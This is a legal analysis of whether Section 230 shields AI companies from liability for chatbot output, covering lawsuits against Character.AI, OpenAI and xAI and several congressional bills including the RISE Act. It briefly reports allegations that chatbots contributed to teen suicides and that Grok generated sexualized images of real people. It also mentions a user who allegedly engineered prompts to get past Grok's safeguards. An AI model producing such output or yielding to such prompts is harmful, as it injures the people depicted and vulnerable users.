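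*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, arguing that the chatbot was a defective product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims against both companies proceed. Conway treated the software as a product and did not address Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. The website AI Standard of Care says Character.AI had not invoked a Section 230 defense. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* appears to be mistaken in reporting that Conway rejected one. The companies settled in 2026, so no appeals court will review her ruling.

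In November 2025, OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defenses to a California suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The court does not appear to have ruled on that defense. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner says Section 230 has not played a central role in the individual injury suits against AI companies.

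The suits over Grok's sexual images may force courts to decide whether AI output is someone else's content, because the plaintiffs have raised the question themselves. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 after X users had Grok turn her photos into sexualized images. She argues in her complaint that Section 230 does not apply because Grok's output is "xAI's own creation" (The Verge, 2026). Three Tennessee teenagers sued in California in March, alleging that Grok turned their photos into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, described their suit as a possible test of Section 230.

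Four other people are suing xAI in San José. Three of them say that Grok altered photos they had posted on X and published the results there. xAI has asked to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over*. Judge Pitts, who decided *Forrest*, is hearing the case, which gives xAI another reason to prefer Texas. It is unclear whether xAI has pleaded Section 230 in any of these suits, or whether Google has in suits over its own AI products.

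xAI has also sued a user, alleging that he engineered prompts to get around Grok's safeguards and make child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes it as apparently the first such suit by an AI company. Proving that the user was responsible would not clear xAI under Section 230, since xAI could still be responsible in part.

### The case for protection

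Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that the court should have ruled the other way in *Bouck*. They say that an AI tool's output depends on what the user asks for, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. Courts have protected other tools for that reason. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, made a similar argument in 2023, comparing ChatGPT to a search engine that returns nothing until someone types a query.

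This argument is strongest when the user asks for the unlawful content itself. If a scammer types a false promise and the software repeats it, the promise is the scammer's, and Seeborg's reasoning does not clearly make it Meta's. The argument is weak for the "proven system" pitch because a text generator, unlike the search engine in *Roommates.com*, can treat every customer alike and still add a false statement that no customer requested.

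The Katten lawyers also make a narrower complaint, that Seeborg should have called Meta a contributor to the ads instead of their creator, because a creator can be directly liable for false advertising without proof of knowledge or intent, while someone who merely assists must know about the wrong. The distinction could matter a great deal in a false advertising suit. But it makes no difference under Section 230, where either creating or developing the content is enough to lose protection, and it made little difference to the aiding claim in *Bouck*, which required knowledge anyway.

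AI companies could also argue that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. An article in the Daily Journal argues that this defense should fail when the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people build their sentences from words and patterns they have encountered too, and are still liable for libel. Seeborg did not discuss training data in the published parts of *Bouck*. But he attributed the new wording to Meta without looking for its source in anyone else's writing, so the remix argument would be hard to make under his reasoning.

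### The case against protection

Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the issue in February 2023, at the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He observed that AI can generate poetry and polemics, which go beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, and suggested that Section 230 would not protect them. Those four verbs come from the statute's list of what a covered company's software may do. Because "digest" is on the list, his remark leaves unclear whether Section 230 protects accurate summaries. The remark has no legal force, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

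Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, has said that it does not protect a company whose chatbot creates unlawful content. Judges give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades later, and Congress was not thinking about chatbots in 1996. Cox's view matters mainly because it fits the definition he helped to write. The court in *Bouck* reached the same result from that definition.

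The statutory text favors Gorsuch and Cox's argument about newly invented statements. Whether Section 230 covers quotations, faithful summaries and falsehoods dictated by the user is a more open question, and *Bouck* does not resolve it.

### Choosing between two defenses

The First Amendment gives AI companies another defense, which helps explain why they have seldom relied on Section 230. If a chatbot's answers are the company's own speech, the Constitution limits how far a state can punish or restrict them. But a company that calls the answers its own speech comes close to admitting that no one else provided them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI had good reason to avoid this problem in *Walters*, where it could win without risking an unfavorable ruling on either defense.

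The two defenses can coexist when a service selects and arranges other people's posts, because the selection can be the service's expression while the posts remain someone else's. Raising both is risky even then. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech and held that Section 230 did not protect them. A chatbot company is in a worse position when its software has written the whole answer, since there may be no post by anyone else.

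Character.AI partly avoided this problem in *Garcia*. According to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that chatbot output was speech at that stage, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. A company can make that argument without claiming to have written the output.

A company could also lose both defenses. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law restricting addictive feeds for minors, reasoning that the feeds reflect users' interests and are not the platforms' own expression. The platforms have appealed. Crowell & Moring argues that the ruling should help platforms claim Section 230 for ordinary feeds, but warns that features generating new content may get neither protection. Defendants can argue the two defenses in the alternative, but opponents will quote one against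 the other, as Minnesota did with xAI's description of Grok's output.

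## Bills to exclude AI from Section 230, and the RISE Act

*Bouck v. Meta* is one trial judge's interpretation of Section 230, and Congress can change the statute. Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230 or repealing it. Senator Cynthia Lummis has instead proposed a separate protection for AI developers. None of these bills has become law.

### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

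Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. The bill, *S. 1993* (U.S. Congress, 2023), would stop Section 230 from limiting any civil claim or criminal charge, federal or state, against a service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. It defines generative AI as any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides.

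The bill would remove a defense without creating a new claim. If a chatbot invented an arson conviction for Ruth Hale, the dentist, the AI company could not raise Section 230, but she would still have to prove defamation. State prosecutors could gain more, because Section 230 has no general exception for state crimes. The bill would leave in place paragraph (c)(2)(A), which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so an AI company could still use it if sued over a blocked image.

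*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, from Senator Hawley's office, promotes the bill as a way for people harmed by generative AI to sue in federal or state court. They can already sue, so the main benefit would be certainty. Hale, for example, would not have to spend months arguing over whether a sentence came from the user, the training data or the company.

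Courts may exclude AI from Section 230 without a new law. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks the statute's text already denies AI companies protection for their models' output, but he wants Congress to say so explicitly. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that courts do not always follow plain text when they have to decide new questions quickly (Carson 2026, *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*). His example is *Zeran*, whose broad reading of Section 230 other courts then extended. That is a good reason to legislate, provided that the exclusion is no broader than the problem requires.

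The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is probably wider. A critic quoted on the website Digital Scholarship warned that the exemption would "basically eat the entire law," because companies are building AI into nearly everything. Suppose the forum in Hale's case uses a language model to screen posts, and the model lets the man's false accusation through. Because the bill defines generative AI by what a system can generate, not by what the forum uses it for, Hale could argue that the decision to leave the post up "involves the use" of generative AI and that the forum therefore has no protection. The surviving paragraph, (c)(2)(A), would not help, because it covers taking posts down. A forum that screened nothing would keep its protection, which would restore the incentive not to screen posts that Congress wrote Section 230 to remove. A judge might avoid this result by applying the exemption only when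 AI produced the harmful content, but the bill does not include that limit.

R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* makes a different objection, that the bill could stop "the next digital revolution before it starts." That objection depends on AI companies having substantial protection now. If other judges follow *Bouck*, those companies have little protection for text their models make up. The bill would take away more protection for quotations and faithful summaries. Under the bill, Hale could sue a chatbot company for repeating the forum post word for word, while a conventional search engine showing the same extract would remain protected.

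Hawley asked the Senate in late 2023 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) reports that the opponents included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress. BillTrack50's *US S1993* lists the bill as dead on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended.

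### Redefining the provider, or repealing the statute

The closest successor is the *Deepfake Liability Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Representatives Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, introduced in December 2025. It would amend the definition of an information content provider so that creating or developing information includes doing so through "solicitation, encouragement, or the use of a generative model." Auchincloss's office (2025) says this clarifies that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content.

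This approach is more precise in one respect, because a forum that screened posts with AI would not become responsible for creating them. But the amendment does not specify whose use of the model counts. When a scammer types a request into Meta's advertising tool, the scammer is the most obvious user, so Meta could argue that it only supplied the model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill avoids that argument by covering "use or provision." The words "solicitation" and "encouragement" also apply well beyond AI. For example, a forum that invited patients to describe their worst dentists might have encouraged the accusation against Hale.

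The bill would also protect a platform under (c)(1) only if it has a reasonable process for dealing with cyberstalking and intimate deepfakes, including removing reported material within 48 hours. Under a literal reading, a forum without such a process would lose (c)(1) protection against every kind of claim, including Hale's defamation suit.

Other members want to repeal Section 230 entirely. The *Sunset Section 230 Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), from Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin, would do so two years after enactment. Hawley and Blumenthal are among its eight other sponsors. Durbin's office says repeal would let people harmed online sue the companies responsible (*Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, 2025). Repeal would also remove the need to decide whether AI output is someone else's content. Subsection (e)(3) would be repealed too,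 so platforms fighting a law like AB 2655 would have to rely mainly on the First Amendment.

Repeal would also remove the protection for good-faith moderation that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill kept. The Washington Times (2026) reports warnings that platforms would either censor too much or stop moderating. Hosts would bear most of that risk, while an AI company with no protection for its model's own words would lose much less.

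Representative Harriet Hageman's bill would end Section 230 on December 31, 2026, unless Congress renewed it, and has no listed progress since its introduction in December 2025 (congress.wiki, *Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act*). The *PROTECT Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), also a House bill, would repeal the statute. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill would repeal it and require chatbot developers to "exercise reasonable care" in designing and operating their systems, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026).

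### Liability for what users do

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress issued two days after Carson testified, does not mention Section 230 but proposes a related protection. It recommends that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." This would protect developers from state penalties for other people's acts, whereas Section 230 concerns other people's information.

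Meta could have used such a rule in *Bouck*, where scammers broke the law with its tools. The rule would not help a company whose chatbot invented Hale's conviction in answer to an innocent question, because no third party would have broken the law. Minnesota's nudification ban is harder to classify. xAI could argue that the state is punishing it for what users do with Grok, and Minnesota could answer that the offense is providing the tool.

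The framework would also let states enforce general laws against AI developers, including fraud and consumer protection laws. A claim that a developer aided a customer's fraud falls under both recommendations, and the framework does not explain which prevails. It is also unclear whether "penalize" covers damages or only fines. The framework's section on children separately advises Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation.

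Durbin and Hawley took nearly the opposite position in the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings or broken express warranties. A developer would be liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it had taken every possible care. Harm under the bill includes damage to reputation, so Hale might have a claim. States could give her stronger protection.

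The AI LEAD Act does not mention Section 230. A developer could still raise Section 230 as a defense, since (c)(1) blocks federal claims as well as state ones. Carson told the committee that legislation from Hawley and Durbin would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. If he meant the AI LEAD Act, its text does not do that.

By the autumn of 2026, several proposals concerned AI agents, which take actions as well as write text. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senate negotiators were also discussing a duty to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic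 risks, combined with an override of state AI laws. As of September, the negotiators had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Whom the RISE Act would protect

Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, on June 12, 2025. It would protect an AI developer from civil liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. The developer would earn this safe harbor by publishing information about the product.

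Section 230 protects a host automatically, but only for information that someone else provided. The RISE Act would cover the developer's own output, so protection would not depend on who wrote it. The protection would apply only to professional use, and only if the developer had made the required disclosures.

Under the RISE Act, a developer is anyone who creates, trains, modifies or substantially contributes to an AI product, controls its design or intended uses, or sells it under their own name. A company that sells another firm's model under its own brand is therefore a developer, and a hospital that retrains a model on its own scans probably is too. Each would have to meet the disclosure conditions to get the protection, which could be difficult for a reseller whose supplier keeps the model's instructions secret.

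A learned professional is an individual with specialized training and a license who owes clients a duty of care and "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools. Doctors, lawyers and licensed engineers qualify, but an unlicensed consultant does not. If a doctor simply copied a model's diagnosis into a patient's chart, the patient could argue that the doctor had not exercised independent judgment, and that the safe harbor therefore did not protect the model's developer.

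The professional must be serving a client, but the protection also applies to claims by other people. If an engineer relied on faulty AI calculations and a bridge collapsed, an injured pedestrian would face the same obstacle as the city that commissioned the bridge.

### What a developer would have to disclose

Before deployment, the developer would have to publish two documents and then keep them up to date. One is a model card, which describes the product's training data sources, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. It would have to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers," which would be a weak standard if the whole industry published little.

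The model specification is more revealing. It contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior across users, including the system prompt, which is text the model receives before a user's question. It also includes any guiding document, or "constitution," used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. For instance, a doctor could learn from it that the developer had told the model to avoid alarming patients.

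The developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The bill allows no redactions from the model card. No agency would check any of this, so an improper redaction might go unchallenged until someone was hurt and sued.

Professionals would also have to receive clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits.

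### A missed update

The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. Suppose a doctor uses a diagnostic model to look for blood clots in lung scans. The developer published everything required for the first version, then deployed a new version on March 1 that misses some clots the old one caught. It had until March 31 to update the documents but never did.

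If a missed clot injures a patient on March 20, the developer is still protected unless it was reckless. The patient can sue the doctor for malpractice but will lose if the doctor behaved reasonably. In that case, the patient may recover nothing from either of them.

An injury on April 10 comes after the deadline, but the developer loses its protection only if its failure to update also proximately caused the harm, meaning that the connection is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. The patient would have a strong argument if a proper update would have revealed the weakness and led the doctor to order another test. If the doctor never read such documents, or if proper testing would not have exposed the weakness, the developer would probably keep its protection. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) omits this second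 condition and reports that the protection ends once a developer misses the deadline.

The safe harbor does not apply on either date when a patient uploads a scan at home without a doctor. That patient can bring ordinary state claims for negligence or a defective product, and under the reasoning in *Bouck* the developer would struggle to argue that the diagnosis was someone else's content. The home patient could have a better claim against the developer than the hospital patient, but would have no doctor to sue.

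The April result could change because the bill also requires a developer to "continuously" maintain its documents to qualify for protection. A patient might argue that outdated documents end the protection without any proof of causation. But that reading would make the 30-day period pointless, so a court would probably reject it.

### Are unforeseeable errors covered?

The safe harbor covers "errors," which the bill defines in two ways. One definition covers output that is untrue, invented, misleading or incomplete in a way that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm." If the foreseeability condition applies to the whole list, the safe harbor would work backwards, protecting a developer from liability for harm it should have expected but not for harm that nobody could have expected. A court might instead apply the condition only to incomplete output, since the grammar allows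 either reading.

The other definition probably closes most of the gap. It covers any failure to perform a task that the product "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing," and it doesn't mention foreseeability. A diagnostic model that misses a clot, for example, has failed at its advertised task. The gap could still matter when a general-purpose chatbot makes a strange error on a subject it was never represented as able to handle.

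Even there, many plaintiffs would gain little, because a negligence claim usually requires foreseeable harm anyway. The plaintiffs most likely to benefit would be those suing under product liability rules that do not require carelessness. To claim protection under the first definition, a developer might have to argue that the harm was foreseeable, and the plaintiff could then use that argument as evidence of recklessness.

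### Claims the bill blocks and spares

The safe harbor does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, so it mainly protects developers from claims of ordinary carelessness and from liability without fault. The bill's express preemption clause applies this protection to any state-law claim over an error in professional use. The clause is more direct than Section 230(e)(3) because a judge would not have to decide which state laws are "inconsistent." State claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use would survive. Criminal charges would also survive, because the bill concerns only civil liability.

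A protected developer might still have to go through a trial. The bill grants immunity from "civil liability" but does not mention immunity from suit, and Meta lost its early appeal in the Ninth Circuit because of that distinction. Many of the bill's conditions also depend on disputed facts. A judge could seldom tell from a complaint alone whether a model card was rigorous enough or whether a missed update caused an injury.

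### Who would pay for mistakes

Critics say the RISE Act shifts the burden of AI errors from developers to professionals. Senator Lummis answers in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI," because developers must disclose how their products work. She says professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make." Her office adds that differing state rules discourage investment in professional AI tools, even when trained people use them responsibly.

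She is right that the immunity has limits, but her answer largely accepts the shift. Doctors are already liable for malpractice, but the immunity would limit their ability to share the cost. If a patient won against the doctor in the April example and the developer kept its immunity, that immunity would apparently also block the doctor's state-law claim against the developer for part of the damages. Disclosure is a fair exchange for losing that claim only if a busy doctor can use it to catch mistakes. A model card might disclose that a system performs badly on certain scans, but a doctor cannot tell from it which individual scans the system has misread.

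Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill for its transparency rules. VentureBeat reports three reservations: a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret, 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and firms might redact too much. The first problem affects any voluntary bargain, since a company with something alarming to hide may prefer to risk lawsuits.

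Carson would accept some safe harbors, but only if they depend on outside review. He also suggests mandatory liability insurance, with premiums that reflect a system's risks, so that victims would be paid. The RISE Act requires neither outside review nor liability insurance.

### Status of the bills

The RISE Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors and no later action, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2081* shows no companion bill in the House. The bill's stated effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed. If Congress enacted the text unchanged now, the protection would apply retroactively to developers' conduct since that date.

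A bill that has not passed lapses when a Congress ends, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill did in 2025. The current Congress ends in January 2027. The RISE Act, the Deepfake Liability Act, the AI LEAD Act and the repeal bills will lapse then unless they pass first, and their supporters would have to introduce them again.
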